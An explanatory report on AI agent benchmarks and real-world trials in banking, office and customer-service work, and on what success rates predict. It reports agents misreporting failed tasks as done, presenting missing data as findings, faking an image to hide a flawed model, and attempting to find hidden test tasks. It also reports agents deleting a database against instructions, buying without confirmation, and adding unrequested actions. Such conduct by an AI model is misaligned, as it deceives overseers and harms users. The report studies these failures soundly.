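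Other tasks depend on the order in which the agent does the work. In one, Jordan Chen wants to close a savings account, open a business account, close a checking account and open a better savings account, in that order. But the bank won't open a business account for anyone with a closed account on file. It also won't open a savings account unless the customer has an existing account at least 14 days old, and after the closures Chen's only remaining account would be 12 days old. The agent has to open both accounts first and explain why, although Chen objects that it makes more sense to "clean up before adding new stuff". Yusuf Rossi's exchanges in τ-bench had a similar trap, but that agent had the rule in its instructions, while the rules in Chen's case are in separate documents, neither of which mentions the other request.

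### What happens when the agent gets the right documents

For the March 2026 results, Sierra ran each task four times with several ways of searching. The best scores came from terminal search, in which the agent lists, searches and reads the documents as files with ordinary computer commands. In a separate condition, the agent received exactly the documents that each task requires and didn't have to search at all. These are the results for five models at their high reasoning settings:

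| | Success rate, terminal search | pass^4, terminal search | Success rate, documents supplied | pass^4, documents supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.52% | 9.28% | 32.73% | 18.56% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24.74% | 9.28% | 39.69% | 26.80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.42% | 10.31% | 33.76% | 19.59% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 20.62% | 4.12% | 36.34% | 19.59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 15.72% | 4.12% | 33.25% | 13.40% |

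GPT-5.2 leads Claude Opus 4.5 in the first column by three attempts out of 388, which is too small a difference to show that it is the better model. GPT-4o scored between 5% and 9% here, depending on how it searched.

GPT-5.2 has two reported pass^4 figures from this launch, 9.3% and 13.4%, which come from different search set-ups. With terminal search, it passed 9 of the 97 tasks in all four attempts (9.3%). With a search program that finds documents similar in meaning to the query, it passed 13 (13.4%), the most in any set-up where the agent had to search, though its success rate was slightly lower, at 24.74%. Sierra quotes the 9.3% in its summary because that set-up had the best success rate.

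Claude Opus 4.5 failed 75% of attempts when it had to search for the documents and 60% when they were supplied. Four fifths of the failures therefore remained without the search, so difficulty finding the rules is only part of the problem. The amount of reading doesn't explain the remaining failures either, since a typical task involves about 5,000 tokens, or roughly 4,000 words, if the required documents are of average length. The simulated customer rarely makes serious errors on these tasks, so it can't account for many of the failures.

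Search still matters, and it affects consistency more than the average success rate. When Opus 4.5 was given the relevant documents, its success rate rose by a factor of 1.6 and its pass^4 by a factor of 2.9, so the agent seems to find the right document on some attempts but not others. Supplying every document does not solve the problem. When Sierra put all 698 documents into the instructions of the three models that could hold them, the best score was about 12%, less than half of what GPT-5.2 achieved by searching.

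Sierra had language models explain each failed attempt and then grouped the explanations. About 23% of the failures involved poor searching or unwarranted assumptions. For example, when a customer asked which account had the highest referral bonus, many agents assumed this meant credit cards. About 14.5% involved products that affect one another. One credit card, for instance, raises the interest on a savings account, but the customer would gain more by choosing a different savings account. About 5% involved doing things in the wrong order. In another 4%, the agent relied on something it could have checked, such as a customer's claim that the bank had approved a dispute that was still under review. These four groups cover less than half of the failures, and a language model's explanation of a failure is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison.

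Speed also matters, because few customers would wait three minutes for each message. GPT-5.2 with terminal search took 26 minutes per task, with a median reply time of about three minutes. Opus 4.5 took three minutes per task and typically replied in 21 seconds, at about twice the cost. These times depend partly on how each company runs its model.

### From 25.5% to 51.3%

By May 2026, the best score in Sierra's own tests had risen to 37.4%, achieved by GPT-5.5 at its "xhigh" reasoning setting, according to ZenML (2026), which keeps a database of AI case studies. In these later tests, Sierra let each model choose among keyword search, search by meaning and the terminal, whereas each March set-up had only one of them. The wider choice probably contributed little to the increase, because adding a second search tool in March hadn't made a statistically significant difference to the success rate.

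Sierra also reports that pass^4 "more than doubled", from 9.3% to 20.6%. But GPT-5.2 scored 13.4% in its better set-up, and GPT-5.5's score is about 1.5 times that. GPT-5.5 passed only 20 of the 97 tasks in all four attempts.

GPT-5.5 did better than GPT-5.2 with fewer searches (9.1 per task, compared with 19.4) because its queries were more precise. Sierra also noticed that strong and weak agents differed in how well they kept to the customer's request. Many models carried out the correct actions and then added something the customer hadn't asked for, such as filing a fraud dispute along with ordering a replacement card. The grading counts this as a failure.

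The 51.3% comes from a different tester, Artificial Analysis. On its banking page, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max leads with that score, followed by Grok 4.6 at 50.7% and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5%. The gap between first and third place is less than one task out of 97. With so few tasks, each score has a standard error of around 4 or 5 points, so these models might not pass half of a larger set of similar tasks.

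The 37.4% score from May and the later 51.3% are not directly comparable, because Artificial Analysis (2026) switched in August to a newer release of the benchmark with revised tasks and a corrected grader. The earlier grader had misjudged some attempts in which the agent recovered from a setback. Scores for the same model can also differ by several points between testers. GPT-5.5 scored 37.4% in Sierra's tests and between 41% and 46% in Jain and Sandhu's. The Artificial Analysis page has no pass^4 scores, so it does not show whether agents have become more consistent.

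The newest models may not have been tested on the banking tasks, which Artificial Analysis dropped from its Intelligence Index in September 2026. None of the latest leading models, such as Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon, is in the top three. If they haven't been tested, 51.3% probably understates what the best agents could do in December 2026.

### Office work and the scoring rule

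In 2025, before τ-Banking, researchers at Salesforce published CRMArena-Pro, which tests agents on sales and service tasks in a simulated customer database. The best agents succeeded about 58% of the time when the whole request came in one message, but about 35% of the time when they had to ask the user for details over several turns.

AutomationBench, by contrast, gives the agent a single message and no chance to ask questions. The agent works alone in a simulated company with up to several dozen applications, such as email, spreadsheets and sales records, and has to search them for the information it needs. Zapier, a company whose software passes information between business applications, built the test from patterns in its customers' workflows. Daniel Shepard and Robin Salimans introduced it in *AutomationBench* in April 2026.

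In an example on Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard*, the agent is told that a sale to Meridian Corp has gone through, and it must mark the deal as won and notify the right team. The sales records contain three deals with companies called Meridian. The spreadsheets list two exchange rates and two customer categories, and in each case only the newer one is valid. The rule about whom to notify is in an email. The rule also requires a message to the support team if the customer has an urgent open case. Meridian Corp has one, but it is filed under the parent company.

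Six checks decide the grade. Three test whether the agent marked the right deal as won, emailed the correct details to the executive team, and emailed them to the support team. The other three test whether it avoided sending the notice to each of three wrong teams. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AutomationBench-AA* (2026) calls the first three objectives and the others guardrails, which are checks that already pass at the start and that the agent must not break.

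Suppose an agent misses the urgent case, and so never writes to the support team, but handles everything else correctly. It has met two of three objectives. It scores 0 under Zapier's rule, which requires every check to pass, and 67% under Artificial Analysis's, which gives partial credit. If the agent also copies in the general sales team, it breaks a guardrail, and Artificial Analysis gives it 0 too, despite the objectives it met.

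The choice among these rules moves real results across the 50% line. On the 657 tasks that Zapier keeps private, the leading models scored as follows at three dates in 2026:

| | Claude Fable 5, July | GPT-6 Astra, September | Gemini 4 Neon, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives met, ignoring guardrails | 73% | | 94% |
| Objectives met, with 0 for any task with a broken guardrail | 48.6% | 68.5% | 79.3% |
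| Tasks with every objective met and no broken guardrail | | 41.6% | |

The July column is from the launch announcement, the September one from Artificial Analysis' index update, and the November one from its *AutomationBench-AA* page. Claude Fable 5 met nearly three quarters of its objectives, but its official score was below half because it broke rules. GPT-6 Astra finished only 41.6% of the workflows without a fault. Its official score was 27 points higher because it also got credit for workflows that it left incomplete without breaking a guardrail.

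Completing a workflow perfectly is hard because Zapier wrote nearly 12,000 checks, about 18 per task. An agent that passed each of 18 checks 95% of the time, independently of the others, would complete about 40% of tasks. So a score of 41.6% doesn't mean that GPT-6 Astra did most of the work badly.

Partial credit is useful if a member of staff finishes the job, because an agent that has done two thirds of it has saved some time. But the staff need to know that something is missing, and the agents rarely tell them. In an analysis that Zapier cites, the agent reported the task as done in 72% of the failures by a Claude Opus model, 84% of those by GPT-5.4 and 91% of those by a Gemini model. The strict rule, which τ-bench and τ-Banking use, is therefore the better guide for work that nobody checks.

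Even by the strict rule, scores have risen quickly. In April 2026 the best models completed fewer than 10% of the tasks. In early December, Zapier's leaderboard gave these best scores in each area of business:

| | Best model | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing | Gemini 4 Neon | 68% |
| Operations | Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Carbon | 68% |
| Finance | Gemini 4 Neon | 65% |
| Sales | Gemini 4 Neon | 59% |
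| Support | Gemini 4 Carbon | 46% |
| Human resources | GPT-6.2 Astra | 43% |

The six average 58%, so no single model can have an overall score much above that if the areas contain similar numbers of tasks. The order of difficulty can also change. In July finance was the hardest area, and agents met only about a third of its objectives on average.

The strict scores appear dependable as measurements, because two separate tests of Claude Fable 5.1 gave similar results. It completed 31.4% of the tasks in Zapier's test and 32.1% in Artificial Analysis'. But the figures include work by an older model, Claude Opus 5, which took over when Fable 5.1's safety filter refused steps. This happened in about 40% of the tasks in Zapier's run. According to its methodology, Artificial Analysis runs each task only once, so AutomationBench-AA can't show whether an agent would complete the same workflow again.

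### A test where the best score has stopped rising

In *EnterpriseOps-Gym*, Malay, Nayak and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the internal administration of a company, including personnel records, IT support and shared files. Some of them work at ServiceNow, which sells software for this purpose. Experts wrote 1,150 tasks for a simulated company with 164 database tables and 512 tools. In the first results, from March 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest of 14 models, at 37.4%. Giving the agent a plan written by a person raised scores by 14 to 35 points, so working out what to do was a large part of the difficulty, as it was in the telecom tasks of τ²-bench.

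Some of the tasks are impossible, and the agent should decline them. Malay and colleagues report that the model that did this best declined them only 53.9% of the time. An agent that tries anyway may change records it should have left alone.

Artificial Analysis runs its own version of EnterpriseOps-Gym, with 1,117 of the tasks, three attempts at each and a different harness. It gives the agent only the tools that the task requires, so its scores aren't comparable with ServiceNow's. In the July launch announcement, *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA* (2026), Claude Fable 5 led with 51%, though it passed 79% of the individual checks. Success rates were 58% on email tasks and 26% on personnel tasks.

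The sample task in the announcement is to prepare for an audit. The agent has to create a protected folder, fill it with four documents that contain particular figures, give two auditors access until 28 February, mark two IT incidents as resolved but not closed, and delete an old budget report. Five database checks then cover the incidents, whether the folder exists, how many files it holds and whether the auditors can view it. Grading is all-or-nothing, so an agent that closes the incidents instead of resolving them fails the whole task. But none of the checks described covers the figures in the documents, the date when access ends or the old report, so an agent could apparently get all of these wrong and still pass.

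Scores on EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA have hardly moved since the summer, unlike those on AutomationBench. Artificial Analysis' *EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA Benchmark* page still lists Claude Fable 5 first, at 51.1%, followed by two Gemini Flash models at 50.4% and 50.1%. GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, has been tested at more than one reasoning setting but has not reached the top three. The remaining tasks may be harder for current models. But the top three scores are within one point of each other, and there has been no progress in five months despite rapid improvement elsewhere. This pattern also resembles the airline tasks, where faulty answer keys held back every strong model. Only an audit of the tasks that all models fail could show which explanation is correct.

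### Asking a model to build the agent

Sierra's next test, *Hyper-𝜏-bench* (September 2026), requires a model to build a customer service agent instead of serving customers itself. The model gets a simulated company's handbooks, spreadsheets and support records, a client it can message with questions, and software that may contain subtle defects. It must choose from a fixed list of models to run the finished agent and keep each conversation within a budget. Sierra then tests the agent on τ-bench-style tasks that the model building it never saw.

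The best builder, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, produced agents that passed 23.9% of the tasks. An engineer who knew the business well, working with the same class of model, produced agents that passed 82.2%. The models that serve the customers can evidently do most of these tasks, so the 23.9% measures how well the builder found out what the company wanted and designed an agent to deliver it.

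The builders gathered too little information. For the bank, they opened fewer than 80 of about 1,700 files. They asked the client at most four questions, even when only the client could supply 20 to 25 of the requirements. On tasks that the engineers' agents passed almost every time, the builders' agents scored 5% if their builder had asked no questions, 15% if it had asked one, and 25% if it had asked two. Better builders may also ask more questions, so the answers may not explain the whole difference. The evidence on design is more direct. When Sierra changed only one thing, adding a sentence of advice about the agent's structure, a builder's telecom score rose from 31% to 67%.

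Between 17% and 42% of runs, depending on the builder, also included at least one attempt to cheat, such as looking for the hidden test tasks, but no attempt succeeded.

The telecom result matters most for interpreting the older tests, because Yao and colleagues left open how much a better harness would have helped in 2024. In the telecom result, one sentence about the agent's design made a difference of 36 points, more than many generations of models have gained on τ-bench tasks.

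### Tests chosen because models fail them

One objection to all of these results is that researchers and companies publish a test when models do badly on it and drop it when models do well. So there will always be tests on which the best models score below 50%, however capable they become.

The makers of these tests openly emphasize low scores and replace tasks that models have mastered. Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA* (2026), which announced a test of diagnosing faults in computer systems, had as its headline finding that leading models "score below 50%". The third version of Terminal-Bench, a test of work done by typing commands to a computer, was introduced with the words "We need a harder benchmark", because models had mastered many of the older tasks. The best score on the new version was about 34%. Artificial Analysis replaced the telecom tasks with τ-Banking once models had mastered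 them, then dropped τ-Banking about three months later. Several of the companies involved share Sierra's commercial interest in low scores for plain models.

When leading models fail half the tasks in a current test, that doesn't show that they have stopped improving or that half of all office work is beyond them. A bank's real requests would include many that are far simpler than those in τ-Banking. If 80% of requests were simple enough for an agent to handle 95% of the time, and it handled the rest 50% of the time, as in τ-Banking, it would succeed with 86% of requests overall. Nobody has published the actual mix of requests at a bank, and τ-Banking wasn't designed to reproduce one.

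Selection can also happen task by task, where it does more harm. Models fail tasks with wrong answer keys, so a designer who keeps the tasks that models fail will keep some of these. Sierra says it built its banking tasks around common customer requests and checked that each could be solved, rather than picking tasks that models had failed. After the first experiments, however, its reviewers searched the attempts for ways agents had passed without deserving to. The August correction to the grader suggests that some undeserved results remained.

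Other findings don't depend on how hard the designers made the test. Claude Opus 4.5 did the same 97 tasks with and without the right documents, and GPT-6 Astra's 68.5% and 41.6% come from scoring the same attempts under two rules. Harder tasks would have changed the numbers in each pair but not the reason for the gap between them. Difficult tasks also make consistency easier to measure, because an agent that passes 99% of attempts has almost no failures to compare with its successes. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 37.4% of its attempts at the banking tasks but passed only 20.6% of the tasks every time, so close to half of its successes were on tasks it failed in other attempts.

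The objection is also irrelevant to whether a particular company should use an agent for a particular job. If the job is to rearrange a customer's accounts under rules scattered over dozens of documents, it doesn't matter that Sierra chose this kind of work because it was hard. But the date of the score matters, because the best result on AutomationBench rose from under 10% to more than half of the tasks in four areas of business within eight months, although the best result on EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA has stayed at 51% since July.

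## Agents observed in real work, and what benchmark scores predict

The banking and office tests are set in invented companies. Evidence from real work is scarcer and harder to grade. Some comes from organisations that have tried agents on their own work, and some from reports of agents that failed after deployment.

### Real tasks at a research institute

In October 2026 Epoch AI, an institute that tracks progress in AI, tested whether agents could do its employees' jobs. Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe the trial in *The Epoch Brief*. Six models each attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt at each task, without human help.

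Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, scored the models' work against the requirements Epoch sets for its employees. A score of 100% would mean Epoch could leave the task to the model. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the highest average score, 65%. If an employee had submitted the same work, Epoch would have rejected every piece or sent it back for revision.

The models did best on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, and worse when a task called for judgment. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models. It gave them too small a token budget, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about those models. In a design task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a chart too crowded to read easily. An Epoch designer given the same task made a clean,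 simple one.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a November trial in which neither those two models nor four others met the standard for an employee. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra nevertheless have the highest scores on Epoch's own Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 there, compared with 166 for Fable 5.1 a month earlier, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The sellers describe their models more favourably than the trial does; OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, for example, has a section headed "Professional outputs that match industry standards".

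Epoch's eleven tasks, all from one institute, can't represent office work in general, and one attempt per task can't measure consistency. The agents also worked under stricter conditions than a new employee, who could ask a question or revise a draft after comments. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. The 65% figure therefore leaves out some of the work that agents already do well.

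### ShellBench: everyday requests in cluttered folders

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, November 2026) has more tasks and many more attempts. Its lead publisher, the OpenClaw Foundation, makes one of the harnesses in the comparison. The tasks are based on about 10.5 million requests that users of personal AI assistants had agreed to share. A program grouped similar requests, and GPT-6.1 Sol wrote a typical scenario for each of 233 large groups. Developers then built tasks from these scenarios, and four reviewers checked each one.

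The result is still a simulation, but the subjects of its tasks follow real demand. The typical request is 43 words long and comes with 188 files, including emails, receipts, calendars and outdated records. Some workspaces also contain phishing emails. In 90 of the 100 tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol grades the work against a list of criteria, and an attempt that misses any criterion fails. Automated tests grade the other ten.

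Twelve models ran in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning effort, with three attempts at each task. One model could not run in one of the harnesses, which left 53,100 attempts:

| | Success rate | Attempts that failed a safety criterion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.5% | 9.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.9% | 12.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 61.4% | 9.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.7% | 20.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 21.1% | 24.4% |
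| All attempts | about 44% | 15.7% |

GPT-6 Astra passed 75.1% of tasks at least once in three attempts and 48.8% all three times. Some of this inconsistency comes from the grading. When the judge graded 40 unchanged pieces of work repeatedly, six received both a pass and a fail.

One task shows how strict the grading is. The user wants a restaurant that everyone in a dinner party can reach, afford and eat at. A saved listing shows one restaurant as open, but an email shows it has a private party that evening. Another has a table only at its more distant branch. Agents chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts, but only 152 attempts passed. Another 331 failed only because the agent didn't name the files behind the budget or timing, which the user had asked it to do. Counting those as passes would raise the success rate from 29% to 91%.

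According to Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, 51% of failures involved missing information, and in 87% of those cases the agent had already collected it. A user who noticed the gap could often fix such a failure with one more question.

Other failures would cost money. In a task about freight bills, agents recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment in 214 of 531 attempts (40.3%). Of the 26,151 attempts that met every correctness criterion, 9.9% still failed a safety criterion, for example by disclosing private information in a reply.

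The overall figure of 15.7% is not a rate of harm, though. In the 20 tasks chosen for public release, the safety criterion that agents failed most often requires a plan to keep a child's school pickup covered. An answer that doesn't mention the pickup fails this criterion, just as a harmful plan would. Koc and colleagues acknowledge that they have no principled measure of how much harm a failure would do.

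The judge's mistakes could also move the figure in either direction. People who graded a sample of its decisions overturned 7 of 17 safety fails and 3 of 84 safety passes. Because 94% of all safety decisions are passes, applying those rates to 1,000 decisions would remove about 25 of the 60 fails and add about 34 new ones. Both estimates are based on only a few overturned decisions.

### Agents in live service

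In customer service, companies often quote a resolution rate, the share of cases that an AI agent closes without help from staff. The figure usually comes from the company that sells or runs the agent. Sierra charges for outcomes such as a resolved problem, so its income depends partly on what counts as resolved.

The simplest definition counts a case as resolved if the conversation ends without a transfer to staff. Many of the failures in Thinkingbox would count as resolved under this definition, because the agent ended the conversation normally. Asking customers is also unreliable, because people who can't see the company's rules often call a failed case successful, as participants did in the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues. A company could instead check whether the customer makes contact again within a few days, but some dissatisfied customers give up.

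These measures can also penalise good work. An agent that rightly refuses to change a basic economy ticket may leave the customer unhappy, and one that rightly passes a difficult case to staff gets no credit. A resolution rate of 70% therefore can't be compared with a τ-bench score of 70%. To estimate the true success rate, a company would have to audit a random sample of closed cases, including those that looked successful.

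Documented errors show what can go wrong, but not how often. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* lists three:

- The AI assistant of Replit, a programming platform, deleted a live database despite instructions not to.
- OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, made a purchase without the user's confirmation.
- A New York City government chatbot gave businesses illegal advice.

τ-bench's grading would catch the deleted database. It would miss the purchase if the user had wanted the item anyway, because the final records don't show whether the agent asked first. It would also miss the bad advice, which changed no records at all, unless the advice left out a fact that the answer key required. The chatbot is the closest of the three to customer service, and it did its damage without a single write action.

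The Princeton paper also cites an Anthropic survey of more than 80,000 people in which the concern about AI mentioned most often was unreliability, including the work of checking answers. The survey shows how widely users worry about errors but, like the incidents, doesn't provide an error rate.

### No score for human staff

Nobody appears to have published a success rate for human clerks on the τ-bench tasks. Yao and colleagues gave none, and in the two later studies with human participants, people played the customer while a model did the clerk's job. Faulty answer keys limit even a perfect agent to roughly 70% on the original airline tasks, so a human clerk would not score 100% either. For a fair comparison, experienced staff would have to serve the same simulated customers with the same policy and tools. Without that comparison, it is unknown whether an agent that scores 80% is better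 or worse than the staff it would replace.

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects, worth a combined $144,000, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. Evaluators at the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, compare each result with a paid professional's work and count a project as automated only if the agent's work is at least as good. Claude Fable 5 met this standard on 16.1% of the projects that the evaluators could assess, the highest rate at the time.

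The evaluators also tried replacing themselves with AI judges, which ranked the agents correctly but scored them far too high, in GPT-5.5's case almost three times too high. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a building while its 3D model was flawed. To catch this, a judge would have to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect it, and current agents are poor at that.

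### What one score predicts about other work

GPT-5.5 passed 79.5% of its attempts at the sound airline tasks, 37.4% of those at Sierra's banking tasks, and 6.3% of the freelance projects. These figures come from different harnesses and grading rules, but gaps this large must mainly reflect differences in the work. A company can't expect a success rate from one kind of work to hold for another.

Benchmarks predict how models will rank better than they predict how well each model will do. On ShellBench, the choice of model accounted for 95.7% of the variation in scores across combinations of model and harness, and the choice of harness for only 0.36%. A model that was weak in one harness was usually weak in the others. But the comparison included some very weak models, which makes the harness look less important. Among the five best models, the harness accounted for 16.5% of the variation.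 GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 by 4.3 points in one harness and lost to it by 7.6 points in another.

A high overall ranking doesn't guarantee good results on everyday tasks. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first place on Epoch's Capabilities Index. On ShellBench, Opus 5.5 scored 47.0%, more than 15 points below Astra. At its highest reasoning effort, it scored 52.9%, compared with 64.3% for Astra.

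Small differences in success rate between leading models may matter less than differences in price. The ShellBench researchers estimate that 100 attempts with GPT-6 Astra cost about $91 more than 100 with GPT-6.1 Sol and yield about one additional success. A company might do better to spend that money on checking the results.

### Ten thousand cases a day

Suppose an agent handles 10,000 cases a day and succeeds in 95% of them, well above the best scores on the banking tasks. It still fails in 500 cases a day. Now suppose that software or a second model flags 80% of the failures before they take effect, but also flags 10% of the cases the agent handled correctly. Staff review every flagged case and correct the mistakes.

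| Cases per day | Without a check | With a check |
|---|---|---|
| Failures that reach customers | 500 | 100 |
| Failures caught | 0 | 400 |
| Correct cases held up | 0 | 950 |
| Cases for staff to review | 0 | 1,350 |

Staff spend most of their time reviewing cases that were already right. The check prevents 400 failures but requires 1,350 reviews, so it saves money if an average failure costs more than about 3.4 times as much as a review. If a review costs $3, the average failure would have to cost more than about $10. A forbidden refund on an airline ticket would easily exceed that, but a misspelled name on an account probably wouldn't.

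The number of false alarms matters as much as the number of failures caught. When Saeidi and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to check another agent's actions, it rejected about two thirds of the correct ones. A check that rejected correct cases at the same rate would hold up more than 6,000 of them a day, and the company would save little by using an agent.

If the failures are predictable, the company may not need a check. Suppose all 500 failures come from one type of request that makes up 600 cases a day. Staff could take those 600 and leave the agent the other 9,400, all of which it handles correctly. Handling 600 cases is less than half the work of reviewing 1,350 flagged ones.

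If one failure in 100 is serious and impossible to undo, the agent causes five such failures a day, or one in every 2,000 cases. A benchmark would probably miss them. Sierra's March test gave each model 388 attempts at the banking tasks. At a rate of one in 2,000, there is an 82% chance that none of those attempts would contain a serious failure. Even with the check, about one serious failure a day would remain, if the check catches serious failures as often as minor ones.

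None of this shows whether the agent is worse than the staff. If the staff also get 5% of these cases wrong, they would have had 500 failures too, although the agent may make different mistakes and make them faster.

### Not ready to act unsupervised

Some researchers read the low scores as a warning against leaving agents to work alone. Hong and Burnham conclude that current models "cannot yet replace workers, at least not at Epoch". The Princeton researchers argue more generally that "recent capability gains have only yielded small improvements in reliability". They add that autonomy makes agents useful but their failures damaging. They compare agents with systems in fields that set explicit limits on disasters, such as American aviation, where the target is one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

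This case is strongest where an error is serious and permanent. A deleted database may be gone for good, and a payment to the wrong company can be hard to recover. There, even an agent with a 95% success rate needs someone to approve its actions. The comparison with aviation is less apt for a lamp exchange, where a mistake means the shop pays for a second delivery. A company that fixes such mistakes quickly can reasonably let an agent make them.

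Letting the agent pass difficult cases to staff works only if the agent recognises those cases. On the airline tasks, GPT-5.5's stated confidence separated successes from failures only moderately well. In the analysis that Zapier cites, agents reported most of their failed office tasks as done. A company therefore needs handover rules that don't depend on the agent's judgment, such as sending every refund above a certain amount to a person.

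The warning doesn't apply to supervised use. Epoch, whose trial every model failed, already uses AI for some of its charts.

### A low score soon expires

Other observers put more weight on the trend in scores. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report for the evaluation group METR that the abilities useful for AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, which Mollick defines as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer. Mollick writes that its remaining weaknesses are "no longer about simple errors or hallucinations".

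The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in about eight months, and Anthropic has since released two newer versions of the model that achieved it. In an earlier trial at Epoch, the researcher Anson Ho gave AI tasks from his own job. It failed all of them, though Ho forecast that this would change by the end of the decade. A company that rejected agents now because of GPT-4o's 2024 score would be relying on evidence about an outdated model.

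But progress is uneven. The best score on EnterpriseOps-Gym-AA has not improved since July, and still no model met Epoch's standard in its November trial. Mollick's definition also excludes "most actual jobs", because using a computer is only one part of them. Many failures on ShellBench look simple, such as leaving out a file name or recommending that someone pay a bill twice.

If the agent's success rate rose from 95% to 99%, failures would drop from 500 a day to 100 without any check, the same number that the 95% agent leaves with one. Adding the check to the 99% agent would catch 80 failures and hold up 990 correct cases, so staff would review about 13 cases for each failure caught, up from 3.4. A company might sensibly drop the check where errors are cheap and reversible. Where they are permanent, it might have to keep the check, because a higher average success rate doesn't show that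 the worst failures have become rarer. Future improvements also won't help customers whom today's agent fails, so a company still has to base its decision to use an agent on tests of the version that will do the work.

### Tests that measure something other than usefulness

A third view is that the scores, whether high or low, measure the wrong thing. Hong and colleagues argue that benchmarks are often "calibrated to measure cutting-edge AI progress compared to past capabilities", not to compare AI with people. Test designers also prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and companies sometimes train models to do well on the tests. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* recommends regularly trying agents on real work instead, partly because benchmarks "seem to be running into the same bottlenecks".

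The dinner task shows how useful work can get a low score. Almost every agent found the right restaurant, and most users would have been glad of the answer even without the file names. A mistaken booking is also easy to correct. When a person receives the work before anything happens, its usefulness depends mainly on whether checking and correcting it takes less time than doing it from scratch. An agent that meets 65% of Epoch's requirements may or may not save time, depending on how long the remaining 35% takes to fix. Hong and colleagues warn that the models may have met the easier requirements.

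This argument is much weaker when the agent acts by itself. A customer who receives the wrong lamp doesn't benefit from the steps the agent got right, and a bank can't accept an account closure with steps missing. In those cases the all-or-nothing score comes close to measuring what the customer and the company need, as long as the answer key is right. If nobody can undo the action, partial success may be worse than doing nothing.

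A high score can also overstate usefulness. The silent agent passed 38% of the original airline tasks without helping anyone, and GPT-5.5's fake picture of a building could have satisfied a judge who never opened the building model. Koc and colleagues suggest that future studies measure usefulness more directly by having independent reviewers grade whole pieces of work and record how much checking and correction each one needed. For customer service, the equivalent would be the staff time spent on each case, including time spent fixing cases the agent had already closed.
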